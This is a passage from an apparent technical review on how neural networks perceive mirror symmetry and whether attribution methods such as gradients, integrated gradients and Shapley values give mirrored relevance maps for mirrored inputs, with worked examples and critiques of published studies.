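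The comparison exaggerates the difference between the effects of changing shape and changing size. The size test was mild, since objects grew only from 30–40 pixels to 40–45. The shape test also introduced a new kind of asymmetry, which Yan and Zhou made by rescaling part of a symmetric polygon or attaching something to it. The network recognised 87 percent of the all-symmetric images but also labelled about 74 percent of the others symmetric, so it may have missed the new asymmetries rather than failed to recognise the new shapes. Separating the two explanations would require one test with new shapes and the old kind of asymmetry, and another with old shapes and the new kind.

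They also tested the fourth network on separating real faces from composites of two people's half-faces. It scored 81.9 percent, but 1,406 of the 1,786 images were composites, so always answering "composite" would have scored 78.7 percent. The network recognised only a third of the real faces, which aren't exactly symmetric either.

### Shortcuts near the axis

A network can also reach high accuracy by using only the middle of the image. In a symmetric image, two neighbouring pixels on opposite sides of the axis always match. In an asymmetric image made of random noise in 256 shades of grey, they match only once in 256 times. A network that checked just one such pair would therefore be right about 99.8 percent of the time on a balanced test.

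Covering the middle of the image removes this shortcut. In *Symmetry perception by deep networks*, Sundaram, Sinha and colleagues (2021) used images of 20 by 20 blocks filled with random greys, and covered the central columns of some images with a plain grey band. This paper is the preprint of the 2022 study mentioned in the introduction. The networks trained on images with no band or a band four blocks wide. The test images had bands up to 18 blocks wide, and the widest left only one column uncovered at each edge. Half the images at each band width were symmetric, so the band gave no clue to the answer.

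They started with six feed-forward image classifiers, in which activations pass through each layer once, and one recurrent classifier, which reuses its layers over several steps. All had already been trained on ImageNet. Training only a new final stage, with the existing layers fixed, gave poor results. When every layer was trained, three of the feed-forward networks made almost no errors on the two training widths and also coped with bands of two and six blocks. But every network's performance dropped by 20 to 50 percent at widths of 14 to 18. What the networks had learned about symmetry did not extend to distant parts of the image.

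Ten people learned the same distinction from eight examples and then made almost no errors. However, their test images all had the same band width as their training images, so this part of the study doesn't show how well people generalise to wider bands.

**Recurrent connections.** In a second experiment, Sundaram and colleagues trained two networks from scratch on 100,000 images. The first, Dilated, is a feed-forward network whose filters skip pixels to cover a wider area. The second, LSTM3, is a recurrent network that applies the same local filters repeatedly, carrying information from each step to the next. They also tested a transformer, but kept its pretrained layers fixed because training it from scratch would have taken far too much data and computation.

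Only LSTM3 was nearly perfect at every band width. It was also nearly perfect when just one column on each side varied, wherever the two columns were. It needed fewer than 30 steps to pass 99 percent accuracy when the columns were within two pixels of the axis, and 50 when they were eight pixels away. This suggests that it compares the halves by passing information outwards from the centre, so it can handle a wider gap with the same method by taking more steps.

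To see what the networks represented, the researchers measured how far apart each network's activations were for every pair of images. They then correlated these distances with those of two imaginary networks, one that represents only whether an image is symmetric and one that represents only whether it has a band:

| Network | Correlation with symmetry | Correlation with band |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM3 | 0.81 | 0.05 |
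| Dilated | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| DenseNet | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Transformer | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| ResNet101 | 0.09 | 0.51 |

Such matrices can mislead, as the section on activations explained, but here they agree with the accuracies.

The comparison between Dilated and LSTM3 is the best evidence that recurrence helps, since both were trained from scratch on the same images. The other comparisons are weaker because the transformer's fixed layers put it at a disadvantage and the ImageNet classifiers had only 4,000 symmetry images to learn from. Recurrence alone isn't enough, since the recurrent classifier in the first experiment did no better than the feed-forward ones.

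LSTM3 also labeled 97 percent of a set of mirrored photographs correctly, compared with 70 percent for Dilated and 89 percent for the transformer. The researchers made every photograph in the set symmetric by replacing its right half with a mirror image of its left, so a network that always answered "symmetric" would score 100 percent. The result is meaningful only alongside the balanced tests, which show that LSTM3 does not always give that answer.

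The advantage disappeared when the networks trained on ordinary photographs of symmetric and asymmetric scenes. All three reached about 90 percent accuracy on similar photographs, and none generalised fully to the noise images. The researchers attribute this to complications such as uneven lighting and background clutter. The networks may also have learned to recognise which collection a photograph came from, because the symmetric photographs came from two collections made for symmetry research and the asymmetric ones came from ImageNet.

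### Scrambled controls

The networks above received examples labeled "symmetric" and "not symmetric". In *The canonical deep neural network as a model for human symmetry processing*, Bonneh and Tyler (2025) tested whether a network responds to symmetry if it has only learned to recognise objects. They used VGG16, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and left its weights unchanged. They gave it patterns of 56 by 56 random black and white dots, arranged symmetrically around one, two or four axes.

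For each layer, they measured the distance between the activations for a symmetric pattern and those for a completely random one. A large distance alone wouldn't be evidence that the network detects symmetry, because the network might just respond to the repetition of small clusters of dots, each of which appears again in mirrored form. They therefore made a control by cutting each symmetric pattern into blocks of four by four dots and shuffling the blocks, which keeps the contents of every block but destroys the overall arrangement.

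The final measure, d′, is the difference between the average distances for symmetric patterns and for their scrambled versions, divided by the spread of those distances. It is 0 if the two averages are equal. In VGG16, d′ was negligible in the first two groups of layers, appeared in the third (Pool3) and peaked at about 1 in the first fully connected layer, FC6. A d′ of 1 corresponds to about 75 percent correct answers, while people can classify the same patterns almost perfectly after about a tenth of a second.

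The scrambling leaves one difference that a network could still use as a shortcut. An intact pattern has small symmetric clusters all along its axis. The axis runs between two columns of blocks, so shuffling the blocks breaks up these clusters. Bonneh and Tyler therefore also separated the two halves with a gap. In Pool3, d′ fell to zero once the gap was four dots wide. In FC6, it dropped to about 0.6 and stayed there up to the widest gap, 32 dots.

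The design of VGG16 helps explain the difference. A neuron in Pool3 receives input from an area only 44 pixels wide, or 11 dots, so it can't compare two strips that are 32 dots apart. Every neuron in FC6 receives input from the whole image.

FC6's d′ was higher for patterns with a vertical axis than for otherwise equivalent patterns with a horizontal one. That preference must come from training, and many ImageNet photographs show objects with a vertical axis of symmetry. Swapping black and white on one side of the pattern made almost no difference to d′, so FC6 can't be detecting symmetry by comparing the colours of mirrored dots. It may respond to where the edges are, regardless of which side of each edge is brighter.

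### Whether the two studies conflict

Sundaram and colleagues found that object-recognition networks fail to learn a general symmetry rule, while Bonneh and Tyler found that one such network is selective for symmetry even across wide gaps. These results are compatible because selectivity is a much weaker ability than learning a general rule. A d′ of 0.6 corresponds to about 66 percent correct answers for individual images, so the effect is clear over 2,000 images but too weak to detect symmetry reliably in a single image. Bonneh and Tyler explicitly avoid claiming that the network detects symmetry.

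The two studies also use different measures. The distance between activations can reveal a difference that no later layer uses, and a trained classifier might extract more information than that distance suggests. Researchers could compare the studies directly by training a classifier on FC6's activations for patterns with narrow gaps and testing it on patterns with wide gaps. If its score stayed near 66 percent, the two studies would agree closely. A much higher score would mean that VGG16 contains a more general signal than the networks in the first study, or that the choice of images matters.

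Mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning, covered earlier, doesn't settle the question either, because it concerns similar responses to two different images.

### Reading symmetry from the last hidden layer

Barenboim, Hirn and Sanz (2021), in *Symmetry meets AI*, looked for traces of symmetry in networks that had learned to draw a picture. Each picture showed the contour lines of a mathematical landscape from physics with a known type of symmetry (reflection, rotation, continuous shifts, shifts by a fixed step, or none). The researchers trained a separate network on each picture. Given the two coordinates of a point, the network had to tell whether the point was on a line or in the background. It received no information about symmetry.

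They then recorded the 200 activations in the last hidden layer for every point, reduced them to the two combinations that varied most, and plotted the points as a new image. They trained a second network on 1,240 of these plots, this time labeled by type of symmetry. It identified the type correctly in 73 percent of new plots, compared with 20 percent for guessing among five equally common types.

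Accuracy fell to about 60 percent if the first networks had trained for only a third as long, or if they had learned their drawings almost without error. Barenboim and colleagues suggest that the networks with almost no error may have memorised individual points instead of relying on simplifying patterns such as symmetry.

The 73 percent result shows that the last layer preserves information about symmetry, but not that the first networks used it. The plots are distorted versions of the original drawings, and different symmetries tend to produce different kinds of line, such as rings for rotation and parallel lines for continuous shifts. The second network may have recognised these lines rather than the symmetry itself. Drawings with similar lines but no symmetry would be a good control, serving the same purpose as Bonneh and Tyler's scrambled patterns.

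### Letting the tester supply the mirror image

Another approach is to have a program outside the network make the comparison. Woehrer (2026), in *Classical Versus Deep Mirror-Symmetry Scoring*, compared thirteen methods that rate how symmetric an image is about a given axis. They all follow the same template, which in the notation used here is

s(x) = A(C(T(x), T(Px))).

T turns the image and its mirror image into two sets of features, C compares the two sets, and A combines the results into a single score. The features can be anything from the raw pixels to the output of a layer in a trained network.

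If an image x is perfectly symmetric, then Px = x, so T(x) and T(Px) are identical whatever T is. Even an untrained network would give such an image the highest possible agreement, so a high score for it is not evidence that the network detects symmetry. The choice of T matters only when the symmetry is imperfect, as in photographs. T must also not be invariant to mirroring, because if T(x) = T(Px) for every image, all images get the top score and the score is useless for telling symmetric images from asymmetric ones.

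Woehrer tested the methods on photographs and artworks in which people had marked the axes of symmetry. For each marked axis, Woehrer made 12 wrong axes by shifting it by 3, 5 or 10 percent of the image size or rotating it by 3, 5 or 10 degrees, in both directions. Each method had to rate the marked axis higher than the wrong ones. A method's skill is twice the share of wrong axes that it rates below the marked one, minus 1. A method that rates 9 of the 12 below the marked axis gets 2 × 0.75 − 1 = 0.5, and guessing gives 0.

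| Method | Features compared | Skill, main axis | Skill, every axis | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFeat | early layers of a modern classifier | 0.83 | 0.70 | 170 ms |
| AlexNet-C2 | second layer of AlexNet | 0.81 | 0.63 | 10 ms |
| HOG | counts of edge directions | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.5 ms |
| PixCorr | pixels | 0.64 | 0.48 | under 0.1 ms |

HOG, an older hand-designed description of images, scores within 0.03 of the best network with less than a hundredth of the computation. The gap may be this small partly because Woehrer chose the settings for both HOG and DeepFeat using some of the benchmark's images. On the only main-axis collection not used to tune HOG or DeepFeat, DeepFeat and AlexNet-C2 both scored 0.77 and HOG scored 0.69. HOG's score also drops more when the images are noisy.

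Medium-sized features worked best. HOG's performance rose from 0.72 with cells 4 pixels wide to 0.77 at 16 pixels, then fell at 32. In a separate comparison of 17 networks on easy images, most did best at an early or middle stage. Woehrer attributes this to very small features capturing texture and very large ones capturing only the general layout. Growing invariance in later layers may also contribute, since comparing a layer's responses to an image and its flip stops working when the layer responds alike to both.

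In Woehrer's experiment, the program outside the network compares the image with its flip, so early layers with small receptive areas can do well. Bonneh and Tyler's network had to combine the two halves itself, which requires neurons that receive input from both. This may explain why their signal peaked much later in the network.

The benchmark cut out a narrower area around a shifted axis than around the correct one, so a method could have gained skill just by favouring wider images. Woehrer repeated the test for several methods with areas of equal size, and their skill changed by less than 0.04. The benchmark filled any missing area with a constant colour. Filling it with reflected pixels, a common practice in image processing, would have added symmetry that was not in the photograph.

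This benchmark measures how well a method ranks axes within one image. The raw scores also depend on what the image contains, so a score of 0.6 can mean different things for two photographs. A method that ranks axes well may therefore still be unable to separate symmetric images from asymmetric ones, which LSTM3 learned to do for noise patterns.

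## Comparing the relevance maps of an image and its mirror image

Woehrer's scores compare the features of an image with those of its mirror image. A tester can compare relevance maps in the same way, by computing one for each image and checking whether the two maps mirror each other. If R(x) is the relevance map of x, the requirement from the introduction is R(Px) = PR(x).

For an exactly invariant network, short proofs show which methods meet this requirement. Trained networks are rarely exactly invariant, so even a correct relevance map can fail the requirement.

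### The rule for gradients

The simplest relevance map is the gradient, ∇f(x), which lists how fast the output rises as each pixel gets brighter. Suppose f(Px) = f(x) for every x. Differentiating both sides gives

Pᵀ∇f(Px) = ∇f(x),

where Pᵀ is P with its rows and columns exchanged. For a permutation, Pᵀ undoes P, so multiplying both sides by P gives

∇f(Px) = P∇f(x).

The gradient map of the mirror image is therefore the mirrored gradient map. For example, f(x) = x1x4 is mirror-invariant. Its gradient is (3, 0, 0, 1) for the row (1, 0, 0, 3) and (1, 0, 0, 3) for the mirrored row (3, 0, 0, 1). The rule survives if we multiply each pixel's gradient by its brightness, another common relevance map, because the flip moves both factors to the same place. (In a ReLU network, the gradient doesn't exist at the points where a neuron switches on. Software picks a value there, and the rule may fail.)

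The outputs must match for every mirror-image pair, not just the pair under test, because a gradient also depends on the outputs for neighbouring inputs. For example, f(x) = x1 + x2 ignores the right half of a row of four pixels. The row (1, 0, 1, 0) and its mirror image (0, 1, 0, 1) both give 1. But the gradient is (1, 1, 0, 0) for both rows, and the rule requires (0, 0, 1, 1) for the second.

### Integrated gradients and the baseline

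Integrated gradients follows a straight path from a baseline x′ to the input x. The relevance of pixel i is

Rᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the path).

If f is mirror-invariant, the maps match whenever the baseline is its own mirror image (Px′ = x′). The path from x′ to Px is then the mirror image of the path from x′ to x, and the gradient rule applies at every point along it. Crabbé and van der Schaar prove this, both here and for methods that replace one pixel at a time with its baseline value and measure the drop in output.

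The function f(x) = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1) shows what happens with other baselines. It equals the difference in brightness between two pixels, so it is exactly mirror-invariant:

| Baseline | Map for (3, 1) | Map for (1, 3) | Do the maps mirror each other? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (3, −1) | (−1, 3) | yes |
| (1, 0) | (2, −1) | (0, 1) | no |

On the way from (0, 0) to (3, 1), the first pixel is always brighter, so the gradient stays (1, −1). Multiplying its components by the changes in brightness, 3 and 1, gives (3, −1).

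On the path from (1, 0) to (1, 3), the first pixel doesn't change, so its relevance is 0. The second pixel rises by 3. For the first third of the path it is below the first pixel, so increasing it lowers the output. For the other two thirds it is above the first pixel, so increasing it raises the output. The output's average slope with respect to the second pixel is −1/3 + 2/3 = 1/3, so that pixel's relevance is 3 × 1/3 = 1.

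The baseline alone causes the mismatch. Nothing is wrong with the network, and both maps satisfy completeness. If we also mirror the baseline, to (0, 1), the input (1, 3) gets (−1, 2), which is the mirror image of the (2, −1) for (3, 1).

A black or evenly grey image is a safe baseline for comparing an image with its mirror image, but an array of zeros may not be, because the image it represents depends on how the software encodes images. In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) took a handwritten-digit network that used pixel values from 0 to 1 and made a second network for the same digits with 1 subtracted from every pixel. They adjusted the second network's first-layer biases so that all its activations and outputs matched the first network's.

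The gradient maps of the two networks were identical, but the integrated-gradients maps from a baseline of zeros were not, because zero means black in the first encoding and white in the second. When the baseline was black in both encodings, the integrated-gradients maps matched.

All-black and all-white images are both symmetric, so that change would not disturb a flip test, but an uneven change could. Kindermans and colleagues also shifted the inputs by an image of a checkered box, and the pattern appeared in the relevance maps, even with their version of the black baseline. Some image software subtracts an average photograph pixel by pixel before the network receives the input. A baseline of zeros then represents that average photograph, which is unlikely to be exactly symmetric.

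### Scoring the match

Crabbé and van der Schaar turned the requirement into a general test for any finite symmetry group, extending a score that Wang and Wang had proposed in 2021. For an explanation e of an input x, they define two scores:

Equiv(e, x) = average of s(e(gx), g e(x)) over all g in the group

Inv(e, x) = average of s(e(gx), e(x)) over all g in the group

Here s is a measure of similarity, usually cosine similarity, which ignores the overall scale of a map. Relevance maps should move with the image, so the equivariance score is the right one for them. The invariance score is for explanations that should stay the same, such as a list of the training images that most influenced the answer. A perfect score is 1 in both cases.

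The group for the flip alone has only two members, and the one that leaves the image unchanged always contributes a 1. The equivariance score is therefore ½(1 + c), where c is the cosine similarity between R(Px) and PR(x). A score of 0.8 corresponds to a c of only 0.6, so it is clearer to report c itself.

A useless explanation can also get a perfect score on the flip test. The control in *HiLRP* would, because it marks a fixed blob in the centre regardless of the photograph or the network. On photographs of large, centred objects, this control beat every real method on two measures of how well a map locates the object. A tester should therefore also check how similar the maps of two unrelated photographs are, since centred objects can make even those look alike.

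### Which methods passed

The main tests covered several kinds of data:

| Data | Transformations | Network exactly invariant? |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat recordings | shifts in time | yes |
| Molecules | reordering the atoms | yes |
| Objects as clouds of points | reordering the points | yes |
| Film reviews | reordering the words | yes |
| Clothing images (FashionMNIST) | shifts | yes |
| Photographs (CIFAR100, STL10) | rotations and reflections | no |

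Only the last row involves reflections. For that row, the researchers used the eight symmetries of a square, because turning a photograph by 45 degrees creates artefacts.

The results for the exactly invariant networks agreed with the theory. Only two relevance methods failed, and both use random values. Gradient SHAP averages gradients between random baselines and the input, while feature permutation uses random replacement values. In five examples of failure on clothing images, the cosine similarity between the Gradient SHAP maps was 0.06, 0.08, 0.18, 0.18 and 0.21. These examples show how large a mismatch can get but not its typical size, and the images differed by a shift rather than a flip.

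A method with random baselines can also give two different maps for the same image. Running it twice on the original image shows how much of the mismatch comes from this randomness rather than from mirroring.

Explanations that list influential training examples always passed if they depended only on the network's loss. Those based on a layer's activations were guaranteed to pass only if the layer itself was invariant. In a layer with mirrored pairs of features, a flip swaps the two features in each pair, so an explanation based on that layer can change even when the network's output does not.

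The test complements older checks that only change the input slightly. On the heartbeat data, Crabbé and van der Schaar found correlations between −0.23 and −0.62, depending on the method, between their equivariance score and a measure of how much a map changes under small perturbations. Neither measure can therefore replace the other.

### Networks that are almost invariant

The networks for photographs had an architecture that strongly favours invariance under rotations and reflections, but training can break this symmetry. During training, one network's outputs stayed almost invariant, but its gradients lost their equivariance.

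The researchers also tested the STL10 network on CINIC-10, another collection of photographs. The average equivariance scores were 0.87 for integrated gradients, 0.85 for a related method called DeepLift and 0.81 for Gradient SHAP. Integrated gradients used a baseline of zeros, which is symmetric, so an exactly invariant network would have scored 1, and the shortfall of 0.13 must come from the network. Gradient SHAP scored only 0.06 lower than integrated gradients, which suggests that its random baselines lowered the score less than the network's own asymmetry did.

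A small ripple in the output is enough to cause this. For example, adding 0.01 sin(100x1) to an invariant function changes the output by at most 0.01, but it changes the gradient for x1 by cos(100x1), which can be as large as 1.

For instance, let f(x) = x1 + x2 + 0.01 sin(100x1). The inputs (0, 0.5) and (0.5, 0) give nearly equal outputs, 0.500 and 0.497. The gradient at the first input is (2, 1), so the gradient at the second should be (1, 2), but it is about (1.97, 1).

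Integrated gradients smooths out this particular ripple. From a black baseline, the ripple adds only 0.01 sin(100x1) to the relevance of x1, because its ups and downs cancel along the path. But a ripple that depends on the difference between two pixels can survive. Let f(x) = x1 + x2 + 0.01 sin(100(x1 − x2)):

| Input | Output | Integrated gradients from black |
|---|---|---|
| (0.50, 0.49) | 0.998 | (0.92, 0.08) |
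| (0.49, 0.50) | 0.982 | (0.90, 0.08) |

The second map should be close to (0.08, 0.92). The outputs differ by less than 2 percent, yet the cosine similarity between the actual and expected maps is only 0.17. On the path from black, the two pixels brighten at almost the same rate, so their difference hardly changes and the path stays on one steep part of the ripple. Real networks need not contain such ripples, but training that only makes outputs similar does not rule them out.

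Methods that black out parts of the image are safer in this respect. Suppose the outputs for an image and its mirror image differ by at most ε, even when matching patches are blacked out in both. The relevance of a patch is the difference between two outputs, so the relevance of mirrored patches can differ by at most 2ε. The patches should be large enough for their relevance to exceed ε, and the grid of patches must itself be symmetric. Crabbé and van der Schaar did not try such methods on the networks for photographs, because blacking out one pixel at a time takes too many runs.

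Their measure for a network's outputs, the cosine similarity between two lists of class probabilities, can also make the network look closer to invariant than it is. The lists (0.98, 0.02) and (0.90, 0.10) have a similarity of 0.996, although the second class is five times as likely in the second list as in the first. Comparing the raw class scores that the relevance maps explain is a stricter check.

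### Averaging the maps

There is a simple way to force the maps to match: explain both images, flip the second map back and take the average,

ē(x) = ½(e(x) + Pe(Px)).

Replacing x with Px in ē(x) gives ½(e(Px) + Pe(x)), which equals Pē(x), so the averaged maps always mirror each other. In the earlier example with the baseline (1, 0), the maps were (2, −1) for (3, 1) and (0, 1) for (1, 3). The averaged maps are (1.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1.5), respectively.

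Crabbé and van der Schaar prove the corresponding result for explanations that should stay the same, which don't need to be flipped back. They test it on detectors for concepts such as "shoe". The invariance score rises as they average over more transformations and reaches 1 when they average over the whole group. They still prefer methods that are symmetric without averaging, and recommend averaging only if the network itself is invariant.

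That condition is needed because averaging also hides asymmetry in the network. Suppose f(x) = x1, so the network does not use the second pixel. With a black baseline, the correct map for (1, 3) is (1, 0). The map for (3, 1) is (3, 0), which becomes (0, 3) when flipped back. The average of the two maps is (0.5, 1.5), which gives most of the relevance to the second pixel even though it has no effect on the output.

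For gradients, and for integrated gradients with a symmetric baseline, the averaged map ē is exactly the relevance map of the averaged output ½(f(x) + f(Px)). It is therefore the correct map for someone who averages the network's outputs in this way, but not for someone who uses f alone.

**DAVE.** A recent method for vision transformers builds this kind of averaging into the explanation. Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, wanted to remove the grid patterns that a transformer's square patches leave in its relevance maps. Their method works as follows:

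1. Flip the image with a probability of one half, rotate it by up to 20 degrees, shift it by up to a tenth of its size and add noise.
2. Compute the gradient while holding the attention weights and other input-dependent factors fixed.
3. Undo the flip, rotation and shift on the result.
4. Repeat this for 50 random versions, average the results and multiply by the original image.

Step 2 drops part of the ordinary gradient. For example, if a layer computes xφ(x), its gradient is φ(x) + xφ′(x), and DAVE keeps only φ(x). Wróbel and colleagues argue that the other term is mostly unstable, so removing it makes the map less sensitive to tiny changes.

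They evaluated the maps by how well they located objects and by whether the network still recognised an image after its least relevant pixels were removed. In one test, they put four photographs in a grid and measured how much of the relevance for a class fell on the photograph of that class. DAVE scored 65.8 percent on one transformer, compared with 53.8 percent for the best competing method. On a second transformer, the scores were 60.2 and 58.4 percent. DAVE came third on the second transformer when they measured the share of relevance inside the object's bounding box.

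None of these scores measures agreement between the maps of mirror images. DAVE would be a poor tool for finding a mismatch because it flips half of the copies, which makes its maps for an image and its mirror image agree on average for any network. Any remaining difference comes from using only 50 random versions. The theory behind the method assumes transformations close to the identity, such as slight rotations and shifts, and a flip is not one of these. For the network f(x) = x1, the random flips would spread the weight equally over both pixels, just as the simple average does.

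### Flip tests on vision transformers

In *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (July 2026), Jiao, Chen and colleagues tested flips directly. They explain a prediction by searching for a small part of the image that is enough to produce it. They cut the image into regions, start from a black image and repeatedly add the region that best supports the predicted class, until the network is confident enough. They then compare the area selected for a photograph with the area selected for its mirror image, presumably after flipping one of them back.

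Their score is the overlap of the two areas divided by their union. If the union covers more than two thirds of the image, they multiply the score by the share of the image outside it. The scores on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, were low:

| Training | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| GC (consistent gradient-based maps) | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| CGC (consistent gradient-based maps) | 0.13 | 0.13 |
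| Consistent search results | 0.27 | 0.23 |

The last row shows the researchers' own method. It takes the order of regions found in the original photograph and trains the network so that the corresponding regions also come first in the transformed photograph. This lowered accuracy by only about 0.3 percentage points.

Jiao and colleagues interpret a mismatch as a sign that the network relies on different evidence after the flip, even if it predicts the same class. They also warn that the network may rely on different evidence even when its gradient-based maps match. The middle rows are consistent with that warning, since training with GC or CGC to make one kind of map consistent did not improve the search results.

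The size of the improvement is harder to interpret because the selected areas also shrank. On the full ImageNet collection, they covered 55 percent of the image for the ordinary ViT-B/16 and 31 percent after training. Two unrelated areas that each cover 55 percent of an image would overlap on about 30 percent of it and together cover about 80 percent, for a score of about 0.08 after the penalty. Two unrelated areas of 31 percent would score about 0.18, with no penalty. Much of the rise from 0.14 to 0.27 could therefore come from smaller areas rather than better agreement. Comparing the areas for unrelated photographs would show how much of the rise comes from their smaller size.

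The search itself can exaggerate a mismatch between the two maps. If two regions support the class almost equally well, a tiny difference in output determines which one the search picks first, and every later choice depends on that pick.

*HiLRP* offers related evidence from shifted images. Its theorem guarantees matching maps only if every layer respects the transformation. Swin, a transformer that divides the image into fixed windows, does not meet this condition. When the researchers shifted images by whole windows, the activations differed by 0.07 from those an exact shift would produce. The rank correlation between corresponding relevance maps was still about 0.90, compared with 0.41 to 0.61 for gradient maps. The correlation fell as the difference in activations grew, as we would expect if the maps reflect real changes in the network.

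The lower figures show that the size of a mismatch depends heavily on the method, even when the network and images are the same. They don't prove that the gradient map is wrong, since gradients can change a lot while outputs barely change.

The same method can also show which parts of a photograph make a network's features for it similar to those for its mirror image. It takes the similarity between the two sets of features and passes it back to the pixels to produce a relevance map.

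### Faulty map or asymmetric network?

A mismatch between two maps can mean that the explanation is wrong or that the network really treats the two images differently. For an exactly invariant network, only the first is possible if the map is supposed to describe the function from input to output. For any other network, both are possible. A few checks help to tell them apart:

1. Compare f(x) with f(Px) on many images. Use the class scores rather than the labels, and include the dimmed or partly blacked-out images that the explanation method uses.
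2. Compare ∇f(Px) with P∇f(x) on the same images.
3. Check that the baseline is its own mirror image, and run the method twice on x to measure its randomness.
4. Compare R(Px) with PR(x).

| Outputs | Gradients | Maps | Most likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| match | match | differ | the baseline, randomness or another step in the method |
| nearly match | differ | differ | slight asymmetry in the network, which the map may exaggerate |
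| differ | differ | differ | an asymmetric network, so the maps may be right |
| differ | differ | match | a method that hides the asymmetry, for example by averaging |

The first row has an exception for methods such as layer-wise relevance propagation, which depend on the network's internal structure as well as its outputs.

The second row is the difficult one. Blacking out the same part of both images can show whether the network relies on different evidence in each. In the earlier example, f(x) = x1 + x2 with the rows (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1), both outputs are 1. Integrated gradients from black gives (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), which do not mirror each other. Blacking out the first pixel of the first row lowers the output to 0, but blacking out the last pixel of the second row, which is the same part of the picture, leaves the output at 1. The maps are therefore right to differ,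 because the network uses different parts of the picture in the two images.

The ripple in x1 − x2 leads to the opposite result. For the input (0.50, 0.49), integrated gradients assigned a relevance of 0.92 to the first pixel. In the mirror image, the same part of the picture is the second pixel, and it received only 0.08. Blacking out that part lowers the output by 0.50 in both cases, so the network depends on it equally and the difference between the maps is misleading.

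## Checking that mirrored parts of one symmetric input get equal relevance

If an input is its own mirror image, a tester needs only one relevance map. The map should mirror itself, so any two squares that the flip exchanges should get equal scores. Take this tic-tac-toe board, with O to move:

```
X . X
. O .
. . .
```

O has to block the top row, so the middle square of that row is the only move that doesn't lose at once.

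Let f be a network that rates boards for X, and let x be a board that is identical to its mirror image Px. Then f(x) equals f(Px) even if f treats the two sides of the board differently, so comparing these outputs can't detect an asymmetry. Mirrored parts of x can still get different relevance, because relevance depends on how the output changes when a part of the board changes, and most of those changed boards are not symmetric.

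If f is exactly flip-invariant, the gradient rule from the previous section becomes ∇f(x) = P∇f(x). With the squares numbered row by row, this means

∂f/∂x1 = ∂f/∂x3, ∂f/∂x4 = ∂f/∂x6 and ∂f/∂x7 = ∂f/∂x9.

The last two pairs of squares are empty, so multiplying the gradient by the input would set their scores to zero. The plain gradient therefore gives three comparisons on this board, but gradient times input gives only one.

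If the two corners get different relevance, either the network or the method treats left and right differently. Relevance maps rarely have to meet such a clear requirement, so when two of them disagree, usually nobody can tell which is wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

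### Symmetric on every real board may not be enough

A network could rate every real board symmetrically and still fail the gradient test, because the gradient also depends on boards that can't occur, such as one with 0.99 of a cross in a corner. Suppose f(x) = x1³ + x3. Every square holds −1, 0 or 1, and cubing leaves these numbers unchanged, so f equals x1 + x3 on every real board and is flip-invariant there. But on a symmetric board with crosses in both corners, the gradient is 3 for the left corner and 1 for the right.

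Integrated gradients can fail in the same way, since its path from the empty board also passes through fractional values. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) shows that the method divides a product of powers in proportion to the exponents. For x1³x3, which equals x1x3 on every actual board, the left corner gets 3/4 of the relevance and the right corner gets 1/4.

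These gaps are real properties of the function, but they never affect play. Shapley values avoid them because they use only whole marks.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. Here the players are the marks on the board. Let v(S) be the network's rating when only the marks in the set S are present and the other squares are empty. If the marks are added one at a time, as in the introduction's example, the Shapley value φᵢ is the change in the rating when mark i is added, averaged over all possible orders.

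Sarpong and Commey list the four axioms that only this formula satisfies together. The introduction covered completeness (also called efficiency), linearity and the dummy axiom, which gives a zero score to marks that never change the rating. The fourth, the symmetry axiom, requires φᵢ = φⱼ if v(S with i) = v(S with j) for every set S that contains neither i nor j.

The proof starts with games that have value 1 if every member of some group is present and 0 otherwise. Players outside the group get zero by the dummy axiom, and members get equal shares by symmetry and efficiency. Every other game is a weighted sum of these games, so linearity determines its shares too.

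Call the marks on our board L (left corner), R (right corner) and C (centre), and suppose a symmetric network gives these ratings:

| Marks present | Rating for X |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| L alone, or R alone | 0.2 |
| C alone | −0.3 |
| L and R | 0.5 |
| L and C, or R and C | 0 |
| all three | 0.1 |

L arrives first in two of the six orders and adds 0.2 each time. It arrives second in two orders, once after R and once after C, and adds 0.3 each time. In the two orders where it arrives last, it adds 0.1 each time. The average is 1.2/6 = 0.2. R also gets 0.2, and C gets −0.3.

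For a network that may not be symmetric, subtracting one corner's formula from the other's gives

φ_L − φ_R = ½[v(L) − v(R)] + ½[v(L, C) − v(R, C)].

Each bracket compares a board with its mirror image. The gap in relevance therefore equals the average violation of invariance over two pairs of boards, all of them legal positions. A tester could find the same asymmetry by comparing the network's ratings of these boards directly, and would learn more, because the two violations can cancel in the average. For example, if the network rates L alone 0.1 above R alone but L and C together 0.1 below R and C together, the corners get equal relevance even though the network is asymmetric.

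The symmetry axiom covers exchanging two players while all the others stay in place, but a flip exchanges every mirrored pair at once. For example, f(x) = x1x4 + x3x6 is unchanged by a flip, which exchanges x1 with x3 and x4 with x6. Exchanging only x1 and x3 gives x3x4 + x1x6, which is a different function. The axiom therefore doesn't apply to the corners, x1 and x3, on a board with marks on all four squares.

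The left and right corners still have equal Shapley values. For every order in which the marks can be added, there is a mirrored order in which the right corner contributes what the left corner contributed in the original. Shapley values average contributions over all orders, so both corners get the same average.

### Integrated gradients and the straight path

Sundararajan and colleagues state the weak condition from the introduction as a similar axiom for integrated gradients. If exchanging two variables never changes the function, the two must get equal relevance whenever their values are equal in the input and equal in the baseline. A method that always meets this condition preserves symmetry.

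Integrated gradients is one of the path methods, which add up the gradient along a path from the baseline to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues claim that the straight path is the only one that preserves symmetry. They argue that if two variables start and end with equal values but differ anywhere along the path, the method will give them unequal relevance for some symmetric function.

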